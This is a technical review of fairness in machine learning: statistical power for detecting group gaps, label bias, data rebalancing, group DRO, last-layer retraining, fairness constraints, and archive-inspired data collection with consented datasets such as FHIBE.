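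√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) = 0.063

or about 6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 68% to 92%. If a tenth of women have the disease, even this much precision takes 400 women.

The gap between two groups' rates is noisier than either rate alone, because both rates are uncertain. With 40 sick men and 40 sick women, the gap between rates of 80% and 60% has a standard error of 10 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 40 points.

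Roy and colleagues calculate the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. If p is the typical rate and each group has n positive cases, it is about

2.8 · √(2p(1 − p) / n)

When the simulated data were compared by type of insurance, the smallest group had an average of 39 positive cases. Assuming a true positive rate of 30%, the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 29 points or more. Between age groups, the gap averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest detectable gap was 33 points, so this does not show that the model treated age groups equally. To detect a 5-point gap around a true positive rate of 80%, a developer would need about 1,000 positive cases in each group.

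Searching through many groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If a model treats 17 groups equally and an auditor tests each one independently at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 58%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes 17 groups of chest X-rays found by an automatic search. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, but the true positive rate differed significantly in only 6 of the 17. Some of the spread in accuracy may reflect the frequency of enlarged hearts, which ranged from 8% to 61%.

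### Two explanations for the same data

Even unlimited data may not reveal whether labels are biased. In the earlier hospital example, the records show a disease in 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. Suppose they also show who has a visible sign of the disease. In group 0, doctors diagnosed 200 of the 250 people with the sign and 50 of the 250 without it, with no false diagnoses or missed cases. Two explanations fit the records of group 1.

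| Group 1 | People | Diagnosed | Sick, if the labels are right | Sick, if doctors missed 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 250 | 80 | 80 | 200 |
| Without the sign | 250 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 100 | 100 (20%) | 250 (50%) |

If the labels are right, the sign is also weaker evidence of disease in group 1 than in group 0. Every recorded number is the same under both explanations, so any model, learning curve or bias measure calculated from these records will be too.

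*How to be fair?* (2024) contains a general version of this relationship. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true outcome, the recorded rate is a linear function of the true one:

recorded rate = true rate × (1 − share of positives missed) + (1 − true rate) × share of negatives mislabelled

The records alone don't show the true rate or the share of cases missed. A recorded rate of 32% among people with the sign could be a true rate of 32% with no errors, or a true rate of 80% with 60% of cases missed.

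An extra assumption can settle the question. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, assume that no healthy person has a diagnosis, that all sick people in a group are equally likely to get one, and that the same symptoms imply the same risk in every group. Then

P(diagnosed | symptoms, group) = P(sick | symptoms) × share of the group's sick people diagnosed

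In the example, people in group 1 are 40% as likely to have a diagnosis as people in group 0 with the same symptoms, whether or not they have the sign. The method treats this whole difference as the result of missed diagnoses, so it estimates that the disease is equally common in both groups. It estimates only the ratio between the groups. If doctors had also missed cases in group 0, the ratio would be the same but the disease would be more common in both.

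If the labels were right, this conclusion would be wrong, because the disease would be 2.5 times as common in group 0. Shanmugam and Pierson suggest ways to check the assumptions, such as testing whether a less restricted model fits the diagnoses better, but these records would pass that check whether or not the labels were right.

Fogliato and colleagues instead ask how much the conclusions could change. For COMPAS, they consider a case where white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but police caught fewer of them. This would mean 12% of white defendants were undetected reoffenders. For simplicity, they assume no false arrests and no undetected reoffending among Black defendants. With the rates given earlier, the share of white reoffenders rated low-risk could then be from 37% to 60%, depending on how COMPAS had rated the undetected ones. The recorded figure is 48%, compared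 with 28% for Black defendants. The gap would therefore remain, at between 9 and 32 percentage points.

New evidence can quickly show which explanation is right. In the disease example, 400 people in group 1 have no diagnosis. If the labels are right, none of them is sick. If doctors missed 60% of cases, 150 of them are sick, and a thorough examination of ten chosen at random would find at least one case 99% of the time. The examination has to be better than the original diagnosis, because experts who reread the same incomplete records may repeat the same mistakes.

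Researchers cannot examine undetected crimes this way, so they need other evidence. Fogliato and colleagues cite American surveys which suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black people for drug offences more than twice as often. For violent crime, the limited evidence they cite suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests. Label bias may therefore be a serious problem for a model that predicts drug arrests and a smaller one for a model that predicts arrests for violence.

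## Do rebalancing and fairness constraints repair the damage?

A developer who finds a gap between groups but cannot collect new data can still change how much each example counts, retrain part of the model, hide the protected attribute or require equal error rates. These methods change how a model uses the information it has but add no new information, and they fix only some problems.

### Balancing the data

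In the 90% example, a model trained to minimize average loss predicts disease from sex and does not use the sign of disease. The example has four cells, one for each combination of group and outcome: 450 sick men, 50 sick women, 50 healthy men and 450 healthy women.

Subsampling discards examples at random until every cell is as small as the smallest, which here leaves 50 people in each. Being male is then no longer evidence of disease, so the best classifier follows the sign and finds 80% of the sick people in each sex. Reweighting keeps everyone but counts each error in the small cells nine times, which leads to the same classifier. If the link between sex and disease also holds among the people the model will serve, both methods lower overall accuracy from 90% to 80%.

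In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these methods on the benchmarks Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, a model classifies whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading cue for "contradiction". In CivilComments, the model detects toxic comments, and the misleading cue is any mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with each cell counted as a group. Its last row is group DRO, which is explained below.

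| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweight outcomes only | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Reweight cells | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsample cells | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Balancing the cells matched the more elaborate method on three of the four benchmarks. Balancing only the outcomes, which requires no record of group membership, helped less. On CivilComments, subsampling outcomes was worse than doing nothing (51.2%), perhaps because it removed many examples from the rarest cells.

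How the researchers chose among trained models mattered more than the training method. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Their selection procedure may explain much of the gap on Waterbirds between their average-loss models, which reached 85.5%, and those of Sagawa and colleagues, which reached 60.0%. A developer therefore needs to know the group membership of at least some people, even for methods that don't use it in training.

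When a large network fits every training example, its loss is almost zero in every cell, so multiplying the loss by a larger weight changes little. Developers have to stop training early or penalise large parameters for reweighting to have much effect. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with little early stopping or parameter penalty, reweighting cells lost 12 points on average and subsampling lost 1.5. Subsampling also took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 33 for reweighting.

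*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can reduce worst-group error for a type of linear classifier whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples. A large cell tends to contain more extreme examples than a small one, so it has more influence on the boundary. The proof assumes that extreme values are fairly common.

A developer can also fill the small cells with synthetic examples, made by altering real records or sampling from a generative model. This balances the data without discarding anyone's records or counting the same few people many times. But a generator trained only on the 50 sick women has no information about how the disease looks in other women. It adds information only if it was trained on data the classifier lacked, such as unlabelled scans from other hospitals.

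### When balancing fails

Making all cells the same size is not always best, as results on MultiNLI show. Only about 7% of its examples contain one of the negation words, so a model trained to minimize average loss already has to learn much more than the shortcut. The smallest cell has 1,521 examples, and cutting all six cells to that size leaves 9,126 of about 206,000 examples, or 4%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding this much data cancels the benefit of removing a weak shortcut.

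Balancing one cue against the outcome also leaves other cues unbalanced. If sick men have chest drains more often than sick women do, a model that uses drains to detect disease will still detect it in a larger share of the sick men, even after the developer balances the training data so that disease is equally common in both sexes.

Wrong labels can also make balancing fail. *Recovering from Biased Data*, by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl, gives an example that can be illustrated with a group of 800 people, 200 of them positive. Two-thirds of the 600 negative people are missing from the data, which leaves 200. Half of the positive people are wrongly labelled negative, so the data show 100 positive and 300 negative labels. The apparent base rate is 25%, the same as the true rate. If the other group's rate is also 25%, reweighting to equalise base rates will change nothing, so the wrong labels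 remain.

### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever cell is worst off. Sagawa and colleagues write the objective as

minimise over f: max over g of (1/n_g) · [sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over the examples in cell g]

where n_g is the number of examples in cell g. During training, the method keeps a weight for each cell and raises it while that cell's loss is high. In the 90% example, following sex gives an error of 100% in two cells, while following the sign gives 20% in all four, so group DRO chooses the sign.

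The objective also protects against some distribution shifts. The loss on any mixture of the cells is a weighted average of their losses, so it cannot exceed the highest one. If the highest loss is low, the overall loss stays low when group sizes or the correlation between group and outcome change. This does not hold for changes within a cell, such as the milder cases among the sick people of group 1 at hospital B.

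Like reweighting, group DRO does little if the network fits every training example, because no cell then has a higher training loss than another. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new data in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Average loss, full training | Group DRO, full training | Average loss, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
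| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only 1 to 3 points below that of average-loss training. Small cells still lose more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the smallest cell and 1.0 in the largest. The researchers therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each cell's loss, where C is a constant they tuned and n_g is the number of training examples in the cell, so that training pushes losses lower in small cells than in large ones.

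Neither reweighting the data nor training for the worst-off group makes up for missing examples. Rolf and colleagues found that a better mix of real examples helped more than either method on image data.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a repair that needs less computation. The developer trains a network normally, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains a new last layer on a small balanced dataset not used in the first training.

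This works if the network has already learned the right features and the last layer merely gives them too little weight. To check whether that was true, the researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Birds on their usual background in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
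|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background could recognise birds once the background was removed. These networks had first been trained on a large collection of general photographs, which may have taught them what birds look like. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without such pre-training, on images that each joined an easy picture to a harder one. The exception was when the easy half predicted the target perfectly and the hard half showed cars and trucks, where the network had not learned enough about the hard half for a new last layer to use.

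Three years later, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) described last-layer retraining as the state of the art for protecting the worst-off group. Some studies had found that it helped even when the retraining data was as unbalanced as the original training data, so it seemed possible to achieve fairness without recording group membership.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested why last-layer retraining works. They varied the ratio of small cells to large ones from 0.05 to 1, separately in the first and second datasets, and kept the amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining clearly outperformed average-loss training only when the second dataset was better balanced than the first. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy had a correlation above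 0.9 with that of a whole network trained with the same ratio.

The methods that seemed to need no group information balance the data indirectly. One balances the outcomes, and another gives more weight to examples that the first model got wrong, which come disproportionately from the small cells. Last-layer retraining is therefore another way to balance data, and it has the same weakness, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the cells approached equal size. The practical advantage of last-layer retraining is that the developer needs group membership only for the second dataset and retrains very little of the network.

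Progress on these benchmarks has been slow. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the 2026 method *SAGE* has almost exactly the same worst-group accuracy that Idrissi and colleagues achieved in 2021 by discarding data, although the two methods may use different information about groups.

### Hiding the protected attribute

Another approach removes information about the group from the model's representations. In a common version, a second network learns to predict the protected attribute from the representation, and training penalises the main network when the second one succeeds.

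Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that this cannot improve predictions when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They use the notation of *No Fair Lunch*, in which X_Z stands for the signs of disease in an image and X_A for features related to the group. They call the method effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it loses nothing that helps to predict the label in the test data. The argument has three steps:

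1. If X_A adds nothing to X_Z as a predictor of the label in the training data, a well-trained model ignores X_A anyway, and there is nothing to remove. So the method can be effective only if X_A does add something in training.
2. If X_A adds something in the test data, hiding it loses useful information. So the method can be harmless only if X_A adds nothing in testing.
3. Both conditions can hold only if the two distributions differ.

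The first step assumes unlimited data and a model that keeps only the information it needs. The theorem is also about how well the model predicts the recorded label. Someone who wants demographic parity for its own sake may accept the loss of accuracy, and researchers first developed the method for that purpose.

Jones and colleagues then did 660 training runs on five sets of medical images, covering 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. When training and test data matched, hiding the attribute lowered accuracy or left it about the same in both groups, as the theorem predicts. They next damaged one group's training data in three ways and tested on undamaged data. Hiding the attribute improved that group's accuracy when the damage changed how the disease looked in its images and the group was easy to recognise. It helped little when the damage changed how common the disease was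 or how it was labelled.

When the groups were hard to tell apart, the method made predictions substantially worse for both. The researchers suggest that in these cases the features revealing the group are entangled with those revealing the disease, so removing one removes the other. The experiments used artificially damaged data and treated the original datasets as unbiased, which they may not be.

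This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models with less group information tended to be fairer at new hospitals, where the data distribution differs. But they used the amount of group information in each model to choose among models they had already trained, which is safer than forcing every model to discard that information.

### Can a fairness constraint undo biased data?

With a fairness constraint, training minimises the average loss only among models that satisfy a condition, such as equal true positive rates. Ruling out models can't reduce the loss on the training data. But if the data are wrong, the model that performs best on them is not the one that performs best in reality, and a constraint may recover the better one.

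In the hospital records that fit two explanations, doctors diagnosed the disease in 200 of the 250 people in group 0 with the sign and 50 of the 250 without it. In group 1, they diagnosed only 80 people with the sign and 20 without it. Suppose the disease is equally common in both groups, but doctors missed 60% of the cases in group 1.

| Rule | Recorded errors, group 0 | Recorded errors, group 1 | True errors, group 1 |
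|---|---|---|---|
| Flag people with the sign in group 0 and nobody in group 1 | 100 | 100 | 250 |
| Flag nobody | 250 | 100 | 250 |
| Flag people with the sign in both groups | 100 | 190 | 100 |

Training on average loss produces the first rule, which has the fewest recorded errors but misses every sick person in group 1. An equal opportunity constraint rules it out because its true positive rates are 80% in group 0 and 0% in group 1. The third rule satisfies the constraint even in the faulty records, where it flags 200 of the 250 diagnosed people in group 0 and 80 of the 100 in group 1. Flagging nobody also satisfies the constraint, but it causes 350 recorded errors, compared with 290 for the third rule. Training with the constraint therefore produces the third rule, which is the best one in reality.

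Blum and Stangl prove that this works in general under certain assumptions. The best classifier must flag the same share of both groups and be wrong equally often in both, with its errors spread evenly, so the true base rates are equal. The damage must affect one group's positive cases at random, or its negative cases at random, and there must be unlimited data. Let r be the damaged group's population share, η the best classifier's error rate, β_pos and β_neg the fractions of the group's positive and negative cases that remain in the data, and ν the fraction of the remaining positive cases mislabelled as negative. The constraint avoids flagging nobody if

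(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r · [(1 − η) · β_pos · (1 − 2ν) − η · β_neg] > 0

In the example, r is 0.5, η is 0.2, ν is 0.6 and nobody is missing, so the left side is 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.12. A similar inequality rules out flagging everyone. Both inequalities hold for any amount of damage if the damaged group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, because the undamaged group is then large enough that flagging nobody in it would cause too many errors.

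*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. It also extends the result to cases where some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others', provided the base rates remain equal.

Other remedies recover the best classifier from fewer kinds of damage, according to Blum and Stangl:

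| Remedy | Missing positive cases | Wrong labels | Missing cases and wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds constraint | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalised odds fails when only one group has wrong labels, because the best classifier correctly flags that group's undiagnosed patients and the records count them as false positives. Demographic parity can fail even when missing cases are the only problem. If half of each group is positive but half of group 1's positive cases are missing from the data, a perfect classifier flags half of group 0 in the data but only a third of group 1.

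The repair relies on the assumption of equal base rates, which the records can't confirm. If the diagnoses in the example are right and the disease is rarer in group 1, the constraint still selects the third rule. That rule makes 190 errors in group 1 instead of 100, although it also finds 80 sick people whom average-loss training would have missed.

### Constraints on real data and after a shift

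Sharma and colleagues tested nine fairness methods on four standard datasets and one artificial one. They made 110 versions of each dataset by removing people or changing labels in the training data, and left the test data unchanged. Many of the methods became less accurate and less fair as the damage grew. An ordinary logistic regression with no fairness requirement was relatively stable, and often fairer than methods designed for fairness.

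Three methods still performed well. Two reweight the data, and the third, exponentiated gradient, meets a fairness constraint by training on a series of reweighted datasets and combining the resulting models at random. Sharma and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss of one of the reweighting methods when cases are missing, but the bound is too loose to be useful. Even with unlimited data, the bound is 16/α³ times the best possible loss, where α is the size of the smallest cell divided by that of the largest. If those cells contain 50 and 450 people, the bound is 11,664 times the best possible loss.

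Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, ask when a constraint helps if group sizes change but each group's errors stay the same. Suppose average-loss training gives an error of 5% in the majority and 25% in the minority, and a model constrained to equal errors gives 10% in both. The constrained model is more accurate overall if the majority's population share is below

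(25 − 10) / (25 − 5) = 75%

The constraint raises the average error from 7% to 10% if the majority is 90% of the people the model serves, but lowers it from 15% to 10% if the majority is half of them. So enforcing equal error rates improves overall accuracy when the minority's share is much larger in use than in training, and reduces it when the two shares are similar.

The benefit of constraints such as equalised odds, which compare people with the same outcome, depends on what has changed. Maity and colleagues prove that such a constraint can fully undo a change in the mix of groups among people with each outcome if the best model for the new population is fair and the overall frequency of each outcome stays the same. Without a condition like the second, the constraint can do harm even when the best model is fair. Constraints can also do harm in another way, as when the lender enforced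 demographic parity and then moved to a town with equal repayment rates.

The researchers resampled the COMPAS test set to meet these conditions, with equal numbers in four groups defined by sex and race. Even on this test set, which was built to suit the theory, enforcing equalised odds raised accuracy only modestly, from 63.4% to 65.2%. On test data like the training data, it lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 66.0%.

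### Equality by making one group worse off

A developer can meet a constraint on the gap between groups by improving results for one group or worsening them for the other. The hospital model from the first example detects 90% of sick people in group 0 and 70% in group 1. If the developer ignores two in every nine alerts for group 0, both rates are 70% and the model passes an equal opportunity audit. But the hospital then misses 20 more of every 100 sick people in group 0, and nobody in group 1 is better off.

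Jones and colleagues write that fairness methods often achieve equality by worsening predictions for some or all groups, which researchers call levelling down. They cite several studies of this effect, including one from 2022 by Zietlow and colleagues, and think it is probably unacceptable in fields such as medical diagnosis.

Levelling down is most likely when the worse-served group has too few examples or less informative inputs, because a fairness constraint doesn't add examples or make inputs more informative. It doesn't improve the group DRO objective, because harming the better-served group never reduces the highest group loss. Group DRO can still make results worse for the better-served group if doing so improves them for the worst-off group. A developer can detect levelling down by comparing each group's error rates before and after the repair, but not from the gap between groups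 alone.

| Source of the gap | Remedy for existing data or models | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | Reweighting or group DRO, with limited benefit | Moderate: real examples helped more on image data |
| A correlation that will not hold in use | Balance the cells, use group DRO or retrain the last layer on balanced data | Strong on benchmarks, though equal cells are not always best |
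| Label bias or missing positive cases, with equal true base rates | Equal opportunity constraint | Proof under strict assumptions; mixed results in tests with artificial damage |
| A change in group sizes | Group DRO, or a constraint that equalises errors | Proof, with small gains on real data |
| A disease that looks different in one group's training images only | Hide the attribute, if the group is easy to recognise | Limited: artificial damage only, and harmful where groups are hard to tell apart |

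## How should data about people be collected, and what does the law require?

Reweighting a dataset or constraining a model adds no information about people whom the data leave out or describe badly, so somebody has to collect it. In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) argue that machine learning needs a specialised field for collecting and labelling data. They think it could borrow its methods from archives, which have gathered records of people for thousands of years.

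They argue by analogy with archives. They give reasons to expect that better procedures would produce better data, but they trained no models and did not measure the effect. They think the comparison suits text and images best, because archives mostly hold documents and photographs.

### Taking what is available or deciding what to look for

Jo and Gebru place ways of collecting data on a scale. At the "laissez-faire" end, a developer downloads photographs from Flickr to train a face recognition program and pays little attention to who is in them. At the "interventionist" end, the staff of an archive such as Stanford's Hoover Archives decide in advance what the collection is for, search for it and reject what does not fit. Community archives, in which a group collects its own records, lie in between. Jo and Gebru do not think one point on the scale is best for every project.

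They argue for more intervention because historical and representational bias, which resemble the first two categories in Suresh and Guttag's list, exist before anyone assembles a dataset. Their example of historical bias is the small number of women who have been presidents. They use "representational bias" to mean a gap between the population and the part of it that appears in digital data. For example, they report that social stigma discourages women in the United Arab Emirates from photographing their faces, so few such pictures exist.

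Collectors can reduce representational bias by looking for people in other places. To address historical bias, they have to decide whether the dataset should mirror the world at all. Jo and Gebru want collectors to deal with both biases before they turn to sampling and weighting. Weighting cannot make up for records that no longer exist, such as those that Gestapo officers burned at the end of the Second World War.

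Edited sources do not solve the problem either. News articles pass through an editorial board, but each outlet selects topics and opinions for its own readers. Researchers often choose a source because it is convenient. Judging by their titles, at least 21 papers at one 2019 conference on language processing used Twitter, other social media or online news.

### Five lessons from archives

| Issue | What archives do | What Jo and Gebru propose for machine learning |
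|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Publish a mission statement and a policy on what to collect | Give each dataset a mission statement and keep it open to new contributions |
| Consent | Let communities collect, describe and restrict their own records | Seek out missing groups, and let contributors describe their data and mark what is sensitive |
| Power | Share costs and holdings through consortia | Form data consortia that include small institutions |
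| Transparency | Record why staff accepted or rejected material, with several levels of review | Record what enters and leaves a dataset, and have several people supervise it |
| Ethics and privacy | Employ professionals who can lose their membership for breaking a code of conduct | Make data collection a full-time profession, with organisations that review violations |

Archives mainly kept the papers of governments and elites until the 1960s, when social historians took an interest in everyone else. Many archives now publicly commit to documenting particular groups. The Schlesinger Library at Radcliffe, for example, documents women's lives. Jo and Gebru suggest that an image dataset could similarly have the mission of "collecting images of women in various occupations". Outsiders would then know what to contribute, and critics could check whether the contents match the mission. This takes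 more work than downloading whatever is available, because someone has to know which groups to look for and where to find them.

On **consent**, they object that most projects which pay the public to label data offer a fixed list of labels, which reflects the views of whoever wrote it. The United States census, for example, had three racial categories in 1860 and eight in 1890. The alternative they favour is Mukurtu, a system on which indigenous communities store their own material, describe it in their own words and control who may see it. Some foundations also send digitising equipment to rural areas so that people there can contribute.

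Critics of community archives say that quality falls as more people take part. A developer would also face a difficulty if every community used its own categories, because someone would have to match them up before comparing error rates between groups.

The lesson about **power** starts with the fact that large companies can afford extra labels, secure storage and legal compliance more easily than small ones. Libraries dealt with a similar problem by forming consortia to buy and store material together, and by 2003 an international coalition of these consortia had more than 170 members. But consortia also created bureaucracy, and richer members could dominate them. Technology companies have another reason not to join one, because their datasets are worth money.

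Archives make their collections transparent by recording how they select material as well as what they hold. At the Hoover Archives, a mission statement defines the subject and a collection policy specifies what to look for. Staff then judge whether each set of documents is worth keeping, and other staff index it and may still discard items. A similar record for C4, the web corpus described earlier, could have shown its makers how much African American English their list of "bad" words was removing.

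Codes of ethics work in archives partly because most archivists do the job full time and belong to professional bodies that can expel them. Jo and Gebru argue that belonging to such a body would help data collectors resist employers who want to cut corners. They concede that archives have found no foolproof way to enforce their codes.

### GPT-2 and the links on Reddit

Jo and Gebru show how the lessons would apply to WebText, the 8 million documents (about 40 gigabytes) on which OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2. OpenAI gathered pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three more votes for than against. It removed Wikipedia pages and skipped forums listed as sexually explicit or offensive. Jo and Gebru call this approach laissez-faire. They also call the vote threshold arbitrary, because bots and spurious votes distort the counts.

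OpenAI said it wanted a large and varied collection that would help a model with many language tasks. Jo and Gebru infer other advantages that OpenAI didn't state: the pages were free and recent, they resembled the web text used in common tests, and few researchers would question a source as familiar as Reddit.

A 2013 survey found that American Reddit users were disproportionately male, urban and in their late teens or twenties. Reddit users chose the links used to build WebText, but other people wrote many of the pages, so a retired columnist's article could be included if enough young men liked it. The survey therefore gives some indication of whose interests WebText over-represents, but little indication of who wrote it.

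Jo and Gebru draft a mission statement for WebText that gives the corpus's origin, size and purpose, notes that it had almost no human filtering, and limits its use to research. The statement would warn people against treating the corpus as a sample of English in general, though it would not change the data.

A second mission statement, drafted for a developer who wants a comprehensive model of English, describes a complementary dataset of language from Americans who seldom write online. The dataset would concentrate on everyday speech across classes, ages, levels of education and immigration status. The collectors would look for older people, women, rural residents, immigrant neighbourhoods and places with poor internet access. They would search community archives for existing material, send out recording kits or staff, and conduct interviews and oral histories. Full-time employees bound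 by a code of ethics would do the work, and a committee with outside experts would decide what to do with private or extremist material.

At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech yields 9,000 words, or about 50 kilobytes of text. For interviews to make up 5% of a corpus that combines them with WebText, the collectors would need roughly 2.1 gigabytes, or about 42,000 hours of speech. An interviewer who recorded 1,000 hours a year would need 42 years, not counting transcription. Existing archives could supply some of the speech, but WebText is small by current standards, and a larger corpus would need more interviews to reach the same share.

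The new text would teach a model words and constructions that are rare online. How much this improved predictions for people who use them would depend on how much their language differs from the text the model was already trained on, as in the experiments on adding people from missing groups. The new text would not remove the stereotypes in the original 40 gigabytes.

Jo and Gebru acknowledge the main obstacles to collecting data carefully. Datasets for machine learning are usually larger than archives, and hiring staff, keeping records and targeting collection take time and money. Companies have reasons to keep data private and to concentrate on likely customers. Careful selection also gives power to the people who choose the data, and political or social pressure may influence them.

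They reply that institutions can share the costs, and that several layers of review spread power more widely than leaving the choice to one engineer. The second reply is incomplete because a committee spreads power only among its members, so the people in the data gain none unless some of them sit on it.

### From datasheets to shared standards

Of the five proposals, documentation has spread the furthest. In 2018, Gebru and other researchers proposed "datasheets", sets of questions that a dataset's makers answer about how they collected it. By 2020, large institutions were adopting datasheets and similar forms, according to Jo and Gebru.

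A datasheet can show that a hospital's images all come from one city, or that a program wrote the labels, but it may not show how often the labels are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues note that most prominent documentation frameworks are qualitative, and they designed their Data Bias Profile to add numbers.

Health researchers have since agreed on their own standard. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 recommendations from an international programme called STANDING Together. They cover how publishers of health datasets should document the contents and limitations of their data, and how users should find and reduce biases that could widen health inequalities. Gianfrancesco and colleagues had mostly addressed the developers and users of decision tools, but these recommendations also apply to those who release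 the data.

More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed in some way. The programme used the Delphi method, in which experts vote on proposals over several rounds and see revised versions in between. A total of 194 participants voted on 32 draft items. In the online rounds, an item was dropped only if at least 75% voted to exclude it. Twenty-six people attended a final two-day meeting, where an item needed 70% of the votes to stay.

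The results show what a broad group of specialists considers good practice, but the programme did not test whether datasets that follow the recommendations produce fairer models. Alderman and colleagues say they want to prompt questions rather than supply a checklist. They also argue that every dataset has limitations, so readers should welcome a frank account of them and treat its absence as another limitation.

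Some data problems are easy to miss in a summary table. A small group can disappear into a category such as "other" or "mixed". Some researchers also delete the records of patients whose gender is neither male nor female, which makes the remaining data look complete.

### An image dataset with consent

Developers who want to test an image model for unfairness have had few good choices. They could use public datasets with legal or ethical problems, small datasets collected with consent, private data that outsiders cannot inspect, or withdrawn datasets that still circulate, or they could skip the test. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes these options and offers an alternative from Sony AI, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE).

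FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. Participants submitted pictures of themselves through data companies that Sony hired, and stated their own age, pronouns and ancestry. They consented to specific uses and can withdraw at any time without losing their pay. Sony promises to replace withdrawn images as far as possible. The researchers used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates, then checked every picture by hand. They required the companies to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to participants was 12 times that.

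By comparison, most of the 27 datasets that Xiang and colleagues reviewed came from the web, and their makers had withdrawn seven of them. Only four datasets in the comparison mentioned consent. FHIBE also covers different parts of the world from COCO, a widely used collection of web photographs. The figures for COCO here are estimates.

| Region | FHIBE | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 3.0% |
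| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 11.4% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 34.2% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| North America | 6.0% | 48.3% |

FHIBE does not match the world's population either, but it does not have to, because it is meant for testing models. A tester can calculate each group's error separately if the group has enough images, and Europe has about 450.

The researchers tested existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and estimating body poses, and tested models that answer questions about pictures. They confirmed several known biases and found some new ones. Models performed worse on older people, and general-purpose models strongly associated people's pronouns and ancestry with stereotypes.

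FHIBE is less informative about narrow groups. Age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together divide it into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on nine images has a standard error of 10 percentage points, even if each image shows a different person. FHIBE can still be used to detect gaps between groups, but it is too small to supply the training data needed to close them. It is far smaller than the sets of about 48,000 X-rays on which Larrazabal and colleagues trained each model.

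FHIBE shows that a company can obtain consent and pay people when it wants a few thousand images for testing. There is much less sign of the institutions Jo and Gebru hoped for. Sony built FHIBE with hired suppliers, not through a consortium. Neither FHIBE nor STANDING Together makes data collectors answer to a professional body that could expel them.

### When inclusion exposes people

Including a group in a dataset can harm it, as can leaving it out. Jo and Gebru reproduce an article that *Life* magazine published in 1941, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, which claimed to teach readers to tell Japanese people from Chinese people by their features. They warn that face recognition could single out a group in the same way, and that large collections of faces labelled by physical traits make this easier. Yet they want varied training images for melanoma detection programs, so that the programs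 work on every skin colour.

Whether collecting more data about a group helps its members depends on what the model does and who controls it. A patient benefits from a correct diagnosis, but someone the police are looking for may not benefit from a correct face recognition match, particularly if their offence was attending a protest. More training pictures of a minority might reduce the false matches that contribute to wrongful arrests, but they might also make members of that minority easier to track. Measures such as the equal opportunity gap count only mistakes, so they don't measure any harm that an accurate system causes.

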